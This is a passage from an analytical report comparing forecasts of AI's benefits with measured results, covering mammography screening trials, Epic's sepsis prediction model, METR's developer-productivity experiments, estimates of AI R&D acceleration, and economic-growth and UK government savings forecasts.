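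The workload forecasts varied more. Lång and colleagues cited an estimated reduction of about 20 percent if no radiologist read the scans given either of the two lowest scores. Ridley's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* describes a Swedish simulation, using scans from over 7,000 women, in which the workload fell by more than half. In MASAI, where a radiologist still read every scan, it fell by 44 percent, which is between the two forecasts.

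Some programmes began using AI without waiting for the trial. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes its non-randomised use in Germany's national programme. The European panel concluded that MASAI confirmed a role for AI-supported reading, but this expert advice does not commit any country to dropping the second reader. A programme that did so would be relying on results from one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists.

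### Epic's sepsis model at Michigan

Epic's model uses a patient's record to calculate a sepsis score from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes. Epic developed it on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an accuracy of 76 to 83 percent, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Accuracy here means the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it. Random guessing would give 50 percent, and a perfect model would give 100 percent.

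Researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18 percent. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis.

An alert is most useful when staff have not already recognised the sepsis. Of the cases that the model flagged, only 183 involved patients who had not received timely antibiotics:

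> 2,552 − 1,709 = 843 cases of sepsis flagged
>
> 6,971 ÷ 843 = about 8 patients to check for each case of sepsis
>
> 6,971 ÷ 183 = about 38 patients to check for each case that staff had missed

If staff checked each patient only once and each check took ten minutes, they would spend over six hours finding one such patient. A hospital might well think that worthwhile. But if staff responded to every alert, they would make 109 evaluations for each case of sepsis, missed or not, according to Healthcare Innovation. Staff who face that many false alarms may start to ignore the alerts.

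The model also flagged only about a fifth of the patients whose treatment was late. Of the 1,709 patients it missed, about 60 percent got timely antibiotics anyway. Neither the model nor the staff caught the other 680 or so in time.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team, and that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed (Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more cases, and the choice of threshold can't explain the low AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds. The Michigan team better explained the low AUC by noting that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, while the team used clinical criteria.

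A 2026 meta-analysis described in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* found results similar to Michigan's, with an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. Most of the studies tested the first version. Another study found that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

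### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a redesigned model that hospitals can train on their own patients. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, and this time later testing supported the claim. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. The first version scored 0.65 to 0.84 in the same hospitals.

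The model still produced false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of cases, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within the next 12 hours. The 60 percent excludes patients who became septic in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably. At Michigan they made up 30 percent of sepsis cases, so the model would flag only about 42 percent of all cases there (0.70 × 0.60).

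The reported AUC also depends on which patients the researchers include. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. Its AUC was 0.89 on the definition of sepsis used to train it. But two thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home, who are mostly easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75.

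By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still had the first. Neither of these 2026 studies measured whether the alerts saved lives.

### Why accuracy on stored data is a poor guide to benefit

A stored record includes what doctors did as well as how the patient was. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order enters the record, and Epic's first model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. Its score could therefore rise because the doctor had already recognised the problem. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters by scoring the model three ways on 77,582 Michigan hospital stays:

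| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that staff were treating sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model did slightly worse than chance. Some of the fall may be because records contain little data early in a stay, but that is when staff need the warning. The second version seems to have less of this problem, since Wong and colleagues found that its AUC fell only slightly when they counted only predictions made before staff had acted.

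Stored data also can't show how staff will respond to alerts, and a weak model can still help. MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland, tested Epic's first version on 598 emergency patients with sepsis, showing staff the alerts for a randomly chosen group and silencing them for the rest. Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that the median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with alerts and 3.0 without. Over the next four weeks, patients in the alert group also spent 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the others. Pharmacists received the alerts too, which may explain some of the improvement.

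Another randomised trial, at a Thai hospital, tested a much more accurate model, with an AUC of 0.93. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that the median time to antibiotics fell from 50 minutes to 46. The weaker model had saved about 40 minutes, and the Thai saving was probably smaller because staff there were already quick. As with the defibrillator drones in Sweden, the benefit depended heavily on what people did before and after the technology was used.

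In the Norwegian study of breast screening, a newer version of Transpara was better at recognising cancers that radiologists were already finding. It gave its top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 percent. The share did not improve for interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings (44.5 percent, compared with 45.0).

### Hinton's advice on radiologists

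In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most.

Ten years later, the number of active radiologists in the United States had grown by about 10 percent (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, 2026). Their average pay rose 9 percent in a year to $571,000 in 2025, and in May 2026 there were 7,469 open job postings. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55 percent since 2016, to 400 (Radiology Business, *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*). Radiologists there also use AI, and one has a tool that saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image (The Star, *Your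 AI radiologist will not be with you soon*, 2025).

Hinton's statement was wrong as a forecast of replacement. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, and Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. Caseloads also rose 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI had made scans cheaper and faster to produce, which increased demand.

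The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, separates Hinton's prediction about reading images from his advice. The prediction held up better. By 2021, Lång and colleagues could cite several studies in which AI matched radiologists' accuracy on stored mammograms. MASAI did not test AI on its own, so it doesn't show which is better in practice. The advice would have done harm even if the prediction had come true on time, since insurers and regulators would still have needed years to change their rules. A doctor who began the five or six years of training in 2016 would have finished during a shortage of radiologists.

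Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he thought he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects AI and radiologists together to interpret most medical images.

### Where specialists are scarce

MASAI compared AI with having two experienced radiologists read each scan, which many hospitals can't provide. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* says that double reading is hard to sustain in several countries because they have too few breast radiologists. In such places the alternative to AI may be a single reader, a long wait or no screening. If AI reduced reading work by 44 percent, as it did in MASAI, the same radiologists could read scans for about 1.8 times as many women (1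 ÷ 0.56).

That is a good reason to start before all the evidence is available, though the benefit may not carry over in full. A less experienced radiologist reading alone may defer too readily to the software, and a country that screens more women also needs staff to do the biopsies and treat the cancers. MASAI's interim analysis, published in 2023, covered 80,033 women and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without (*Augmentation or erosion?*). This showed that detection was unlikely to have fallen much, more than two years before the results on interval cancers. A country short of radiologists could sensibly have started after the interim analysis and kept counting its own interval cancers.

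Hospitals had even less reason to choose between introducing sepsis alerts quickly and testing them. MetroHealth's trial took five months in one emergency department. Other hospitals could have introduced Epic's alert in the same way, silencing it at first for a random half of patients. Within a year they would have had a fair idea of whether it sped up treatment.

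## Coding assistants: expected and measured time savings

In a trial run by the nonprofit AI evaluator METR in the first half of 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to do their work when they could use AI than when they could not. They had expected AI to save them 24 percent of the time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. By February 2026, METR thought AI was probably speeding such programmers up, but it could no longer measure by how much, largely because many of them did not want to work without AI. The main uncertainty about coding assistants is how much time, if any, each use saves, whereas the forecasts for driverless cars failed because adoption was slow.

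### From one web server to company trials

In 2023 Sida Peng and three colleagues published an experiment with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. They asked developers to write a very basic web server in JavaScript, and those with Copilot took 56 percent less time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) points out that most programming is unlike this task. Copilot's model had probably learned from many similar servers, which may have given it an unfair advantage. The developers could also see the automatic tests their code had to pass, whereas in ordinary work they often have to decide what the code should do.

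A company trial in 2024, also on an artificial task, found a time saving of 21 percent. Studies of everyday work found increases in output of 14 to 51 percent, but they measured output by counting lines of code, saved changes or pull requests (sets of changes that a programmer submits for review). AI can raise all of these counts without more work getting done, for example when a programmer splits one pull request into three.

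*Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two years of code editor logs from 400 developers who used AI and 400 who didn't. The AI users wrote substantially more code but also deleted significantly more, so the amount of code written can be misleading. In a separate survey, 62 professionals mostly noticed changes in their productivity. They saw little difference in how they edited code or switched between tasks, although the logs showed changes in both.

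### METR's 2025 trial

METR's researchers studied real work, with the tasks defined in advance. Each developer listed jobs that their own open-source project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split up any that would take more than two hours. They then predicted how long each job would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on that job. When they could, they were free to use any tool, or none. They recorded their time, including time spent on revisions that a reviewer asked for. Because they had defined the jobs before the coin flip, they could not make AI look better by splitting a job or writing longer code.

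The 16 developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. METR paid them $150 an hour. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. When AI was allowed, they mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and offered to pay them for accuracy. For a job that takes 100 minutes without AI, the forecasts and the result were:

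| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent for the slowdown, so the true effect could have been very small. The estimate also adjusts for task difficulty, because the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own predictions. Without this adjustment, the estimated slowdown would have been 34 percent.

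The developers could tell a long job from a short one, and their forecasts for individual jobs had a correlation of about 0.6 with the times they recorded. But they misjudged how AI would affect those times. Even afterwards, their overall impression contradicted their own time records, perhaps because none of them had done the same job both with and without AI to compare.

### Why AI slowed them down

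Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, using interviews, code records and labels for 143 hours of screen recordings. They found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, and they knew their projects so well that it helped them little. The projects were large and complex. The AI was unreliable, and it lacked the unwritten knowledge the developers had built up over years.

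Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code. They spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, and another 4 percent waiting for it. They spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but the reduction was too small to make up for this extra time.

The developers' optimism matters because they could choose whether to use AI. A developer who knew when AI would help could have used it only then, and would have been no slower on average than without it. So the developers must have either misjudged when to use it or accepted slower work because it was easier. Some said that working with AI took less effort, but Becker and colleagues could not establish whether this contributed to the slowdown.

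The researchers found evidence against six explanations for the slowdown, including cheating, outdated models and an unfamiliar editor. Developers who used much the same editor in both conditions were still 24 percent slower with AI, and developers did not clearly improve over their first 30 to 50 hours of using Cursor. Evidence on the remaining ten explanations was mixed or missing. For example, developers wrote 47 percent more code per predicted hour when they could use AI. They may have been doing more than the task required, but those who said their tasks had grown slowed down less.

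The study had only 16 developers, so comparisons between subgroups are weak evidence. But separate evidence supports the idea that AI struggled with the standards of mature projects. Coding benchmarks usually count a solution as correct if it passes automatic tests. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing solutions that recent AI agents wrote for one widely used benchmark. A forecaster who relied on the test results would have overestimated how much usable work the agents did.

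### The February 2026 follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when developers were starting to use agents, which can carry out a whole coding task with little supervision. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the results were an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI.

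| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| 10 of the 16, from August 2025 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither result establishes that AI saved time. The small estimate for the new developers is also surprising, because the 2025 trial had suggested that AI would help more on small, new projects, and the new developers' projects included more of these.

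METR thinks that both estimates are probably too low, because of which jobs and which developers the trial was missing. An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that a programmer has ten jobs, each of which takes two hours by hand. AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the others:

> true saving: 20 hours by hand, 15 hours with AI = 25 percent less time

The programmer knows that the coin might forbid AI on any job that enters the trial. So they keep back three of the five jobs on which AI would help, and do those with AI in their own time. Only seven jobs enter the trial:

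> measured saving: 14 hours by hand, 12 hours with AI = 14 percent less time

The coin flip still gives a fair comparison for the seven jobs, but it can't correct for jobs that never entered the trial. Now suppose that eight programmers out of ten are like this one. AI saves the other two 60 percent of their time, and they refuse to take part because they don't want to work without it:

> true saving for all ten: (8 × 25 + 2 × 60) ÷ 10 = 32 percent less time

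The trial would still find 14 percent, less than half of the true saving.

In METR's trial, between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. A growing share of developers said they would not want to do half of their work without AI, even for pay. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably increased their reluctance.

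Some developers also left jobs unfinished when a coin flip assigned them to work without AI, and one finished none of these jobs. If the abandoned jobs were the longest ones, leaving them out would make work without AI look faster than it was. Other developers ran an AI agent on one job while they worked on something else, and then found it hard to say how long the first job had taken.

This argument depends on the developers knowing which jobs AI would speed up. In 2025 they were wrong about whether AI sped them up at all, so the jobs they held back may not have been the ones on which it would have saved the most time. METR also notes that the missing developers and jobs seem to be a minority, which limits the bias. Together, the interviews and the trial make it likely that AI helped more than it did in early 2025, but the size of the gain is still almost unknown.

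The 19 percent slowdown was out of date as a guide to current tools within a year, so anyone who cited it in 2026 as a reason to avoid AI was relying on a test of much older tools. The trial ended in June 2025, and by the following February METR believed that AI's effect on developers' speed had probably improved. Becker and colleagues had warned in the original paper that better models might soon speed up the same developers on the same projects.

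### Self-reported gains

As trials without AI become harder to run, surveys are an obvious substitute. In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, who said that AI had made their work a median of 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gave reasons to doubt the size of the gain, and its 2025 trial shows how large the error in such answers can be. With AI, the developers' jobs took about one and a half times as long as they afterwards believed:

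> 119 minutes ÷ 80 minutes = 1.49

Dividing the survey's answers by 1.49 would give 0.9 to 1.3 times as much value, a range from a small loss to a useful gain. That correction is too crude to rely on, because the survey covered different people using newer tools and asked about value instead of speed. But using the uncorrected figures in a forecast would be just as unwise.

The speedup from AI can be much larger than the gain in value when people use it to do things they would not otherwise have done. Suppose a programmer spends a day with AI building a dashboard that would have taken ten days by hand. AI made that job ten times as fast, but without it the programmer would have spent the day fixing bugs. If the dashboard is worth only 20 percent more than the bug fixes, the gain in value is 20 percent. METR therefore distinguishes between gains on old tasks, gains on new tasks and gains in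 value. The same problem affects forecasts for whole economies.

In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used a staff survey to help argue that its AI was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey provided little evidence for it, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

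Epoch AI, a research group, has tried to measure the gain without relying on programmers' self-reports. It used three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change to OpenAI's public Codex project. On a small but growing share of the days when a person contributed, their changes for that day would have taken more than 24 hours by these estimates. This suggests that output per engineer is rising, although it relies on AI models' estimates of the time needed without AI.

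### A newer model against an older one

METR's latest experiment avoids the problem of developers who won't work without AI by giving it to everyone. In the pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, all of the participants worked on the same task. They had eight hours to make a script for training an AI model run as fast as possible. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight:

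> 8 ÷ 4.4 = 1.8 times as fast

Everyone had the same task, so nobody could hold back the jobs on which AI would help most. But the pilot compares two AI models, so it doesn't measure how much time either saves compared with working by hand. Fable 5 would have made people 3.6 times as fast as they were without AI if Opus 4.6 had doubled their speed on this task, and 1.8 times as fast if Opus 4.6 had made no difference.

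The pilot also shares a weakness with the 2023 Copilot experiment, since both used a single task whose result a computer can check. AI does less well when success is harder to define. In another METR test, models had to design new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

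An accidental experiment suggests that a better model may make much less difference in everyday work. On 12 June 2026 a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5, and for about two and a half weeks its users had to go back to older models, mostly Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard studied the effect on their output. *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), Pipeline Mag's AI-written summary of Hua's paper, reports that the rate at which developers got their work accepted barely changed, and that starting to use a coding agent had made far more difference.

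This doesn't contradict METR's pilot. The older models were different, and people can add new code to a project only as fast as they can review it and decide what to build next. Two and a half weeks may also be too short for a slower model to affect the number of finished changes. But a forecast that multiplied a team's expected output by 1.8 because it had bought a newer model would leave out all the work other than coding.

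### The pace of research at Anthropic

The largest recent estimate covers a whole company, Anthropic, where METR staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. METR took no payment for the work.

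The public evidence is mainly a combined score on many benchmarks. That score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

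Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. The redacted evidence may well be stronger than the benchmark scores, but METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

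Nor does a doubling in the pace of progress mean that AI halves the time a researcher needs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the researchers must have sped up by much more than that. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve partly because companies use more computing power, which AI assistance did not speed up, so better methods must account for the acceleration. Cotra estimates that researchers would have to find those methods two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, output grows with the square root of labour:

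> labour needed: 2² to 3² = 4 to 9 times as much

Cotra raises this to about 10 because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. The two figures are close, but this is only limited reassurance, because the staff's figure is a self-report and squaring magnifies any error in the other. If researchers were finding better methods only 1.5 times as fast, they would need 2.25 times as much labour.

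Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that the increase still implies coding agents more than double a researcher's total output, if the new code is as good and concise as the old, but others at METR disagree.

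The assessment also suggests that some recent forecasts were too low. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Greenblatt could still be right, because METR's range of plausible values starts at about 1.3. But if METR's central estimate is close, experts overestimated AI's benefit to programmers in early 2025 and underestimated its benefit to an AI company a year later. In that case, reducing the later forecasts by the error found in 2025 would have made them less accurate.

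## Forecasts of economic growth and government savings from AI

*The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, a March 2023 paper by Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, forecast that generative AI could eventually raise the world's annual output by 7 percent, or almost $7 trillion. Three months later the consultancy McKinsey estimated the value of generative AI at $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated that AI would raise US productivity by only about half a percent over ten years. By late 2026 economists could find little effect of AI on productivity in the official statistics. None of these forecasts predicted a visible effect so soon, so its absence doesn't show which of them is right.

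### Why the estimates differ so much

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. The result is a gain in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to all the labour and equipment that went into it. Acemoglu explained the inputs to Nathan and Grimberg (2024), in *Gen AI*, a Goldman Sachs newsletter. AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, but only 23 percent of those would be worth automating within ten years. On those tasks, it would cut labour costs by 27 percent. The published result implies that labour makes up about 53 percent of all costs:

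> 19.9% of tasks exposed × 23% worth automating = 4.6% of tasks
>
> 4.6% × 27% saved × 53% labour share = 0.66% higher productivity

Acemoglu lowered this estimate to 0.53 percent because some tasks will be hard for AI to learn. The matching estimate for GDP is higher, at 0.9 percent, because companies would also invest more.

Goldman's estimate for US productivity, on the same measure, is 9.2 percent. Changing Acemoglu's inputs one at a time shows where the gap comes from:

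> every exposed task worth automating: 19.9% × 27% × 53% = 2.8%
>
> and 25 percent of tasks exposed: 25% × 27% × 53% = 3.6%
>
> and 36 percent saved on each: 25% × 36% × 53% = 4.8%

The share of tasks worth automating matters most, because raising it from 23 to 100 percent more than quadruples the result. Acemoglu and Goldman hardly differ on how many tasks AI could do. The 36 percent saving is an average that includes the Copilot experiment with the simple web server, which Acemoglu left out because the task was too easy. Most of the remaining gap, from 4.8 to 9.2 percent, comes from gains that Acemoglu did not count, as displaced workers move to new jobs and AI creates new kinds of work. In a similar breakdown, Joseph Briggs, who co-wrote the Goldman forecast, also found that the share worth automating explained about half of the gap.

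Neither side has good evidence for that input. Acemoglu took the 23 percent from a study of computer vision, a different technology. Goldman's figure applies after full adoption, whenever that comes, so the two figures aren't forecasts for the same date. Acemoglu told the newsletter that the disagreement was more about timing than what the technology could ultimately do.

Acemoglu also doubted that models would improve quickly, and the coding agents of 2026 suggest that this was too pessimistic. But better models don't automatically make a task worth automating. Neil Thompson of MIT, interviewed for Goldman Sachs' *How will AI impact the labor market* in July 2026, said the software also needs the right information, such as medical records that privacy rules protect, and has to cost less than the worker. He expects adoption to take much longer than it takes for capabilities to grow.

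McKinsey started from 63 business uses of AI instead of a list of tasks. It estimated the value each use would create if applied globally, according to *Economic Forecast*, a summary of its report. It therefore assumed that the share worth automating is 100 percent. The total, which Gordon and Murray (2023) noted was around the size of the British economy, depends on all 63 uses being applied globally.

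Forecasts also depend on how they define exposure to AI. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) keeps Acemoglu's framework but counts a job as exposed only if AI could automate at least half of its activities, so a job in which AI could automate 45 percent of them doesn't count.

### When the forecasts fall due

Hatzius and colleagues predicted that AI would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth for ten years, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 3.0 points. The ten years begin only when about half of businesses have adopted AI. They did not predict when that would happen, and they left the gain out of Goldman Sachs's regular forecasts.

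Dates came in October 2023. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman Lifts US, Global Long-Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost* (2023), the bank then expected AI to add 0.1 points to US growth in 2027, rising to 0.4 points in 2034. If the increase is steady, that adds up to:

> (0.1 + 0.4) ÷ 2 × 8 years = 2 percent more output by 2034

Yet Briggs says this path amounts to a 6.1 percent gain from AI. The larger number is based on the assumptions that growth would have slowed without AI and that some of the money now going into AI would have gone into other technology. So about two thirds of the predicted benefit depends on what one assumes would have happened without AI. Even if US output in 2034 matches the forecast exactly, economists could still disagree about whether AI added 2 percent or 6 percent.

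The periods covered by Goldman's dated forecast and Acemoglu's ten-year forecast haven't ended. McKinsey's estimate of annual value has no date, so it can't be scored, and Goldman's 7 percent forecast can't be scored until its adoption condition is met. Weak productivity figures are poor evidence for either side. Acemoglu's estimate works out at about 0.05 percent a year, which would be too small to show up in the statistics even if it were right.

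### What Danish workers did with the time

Danish records offer some of the best evidence so far on what happens to the time AI saves. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots should matter most, including accountancy, teaching and software development. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after the launch of ChatGPT. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) reported average time savings of 3 percent, or about 14 minutes in an eight-hour day, and no significant effect on earnings or hours. The updated version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), rules out average effects larger than 2 percent and finds that chatbots did not raise earnings even for daily users.

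Most users (85 percent) said they put the saved time into other tasks, and fewer than 10 percent took more breaks. Chatbots also created work, and about 35 percent of the new AI-related tasks involved checking AI output or making sure its use complied with rules and ethical standards. Many teachers now had to detect homework written by AI, and one in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work because of chatbots. A forecast based only on users' time savings would miss this extra work.

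The study can't show whether Danish companies produced more, because its data on company finances stop in 2022. Pay is a weak substitute for a direct measure of output. If workers received a third of a 3 percent time saving as higher wages, their earnings would rise by 1 percent, which is too small for the updated study to rule out. The records also end in December 2024, before coding agents were common. The results are strong evidence that early chatbots did not transform pay or hours, but they are a poor guide to productivity in 2026.

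### Productivity statistics and data centre spending

American output per hour grew by roughly 2.5 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, but AI may not be the cause, because output per hour can also rise when companies work their existing staff and machines harder. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a measure of total factor productivity that removes this effect. It grew by only 0.07 percent, according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, though a single year of this measure is too noisy to prove much.

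Other work, however, also finds little effect on the economy as a whole. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI's effect on productivity growth has been small and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. They add that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. In March 2026, Goldman's own analysts found no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the whole economy, but gains of about 30 percent in two specific uses (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity at the economy-wide level’*). Both findings can be true if those uses make up a small share of all work. If they covered 2 percent, for example, a 30 percent gain in them would raise total output by 0.6 percent.

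AI has had a clearer effect on spending. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that the data centre boom had raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026. Including the stock market boom that came with it, the figure is about 0.6 percent. Companies were spending far more than this on data centres, about 1.3 percent of GDP above the earlier trend, but Furman assumes that three quarters of that went on imports:

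> 1.3% × 25% = 0.3% of GDP

The model also accounts for interest rates, which rose because data centres added demand when the economy was already close to full employment. The higher rates held back other investment, such as housing. Furman stresses that this is only one model, but Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) also find that, after subtracting imports, AI investment contributed less to growth in 2025 than the spending totals suggest. Briggs put the effect on that year's growth even lower, at "basically zero", Futurism reported.

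These estimates can't be used to test the productivity forecasts. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it for anything useful. In a benefit forecast, that spending is a cost. Furman left productivity gains out of the 0.3 and 0.6 percent, and describes the signs of them so far as "debatable and not large". Likewise, if companies stopped building data centres and growth fell, that would not show that AI was useless to the people using it.

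### Britain's £45 billion

Governments have also forecast savings in their own budgets. In January 2025, the UK government's *State of digital government review* estimated that "full potential digitisation" could bring Britain over £45 billion a year in savings and productivity, or 4 to 7 percent of public spending. The consultancy Bain & Company delivered the review, according to The Stack's *HMG sees £45 billion jackpot if it gets it right*. The government's press release said that public services were "missing out on £45 billion in productivity savings" because of outdated technology, which presents the maximum gain from full digitisation as a current loss.

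Members of the House of Lords asked how officials had arrived at the number. Civil Service World's *Automating ‘routine tasks’ could save £36bn a year, DSIT minister says* reports the minister's answer that £36 billion would come from automating routine tasks, £4 billion from moving services online and £10 billion from reducing fraud. The reported figures add up to £50 billion. The analysts had studied the civil service, scaled the results up to the whole public sector and added case studies. Scaling up this way is a big step because the civil service employs only a little over half a million people. Most public employees work elsewhere, in places such as hospitals and schools, and a nurse has much less routine paperwork than a benefits officer.

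The minister expected "a sizable proportion" of the gains to be cashable, meaning that departments could cut their budgets. But achieving the gains would take substantial investment, and the government did not yet know how much. The £45 billion is therefore the benefit before costs. It also has no target date, as Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* points out, so it can't be scored.

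In June 2026, Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the government's £45 billion savings estimate "minister-led hype" and warned that such optimism undermined real efforts to improve services, according to WireByte's *UK Parliament Committee Criticizes Government's £45 Billion Digital Savings Claims* (2026).

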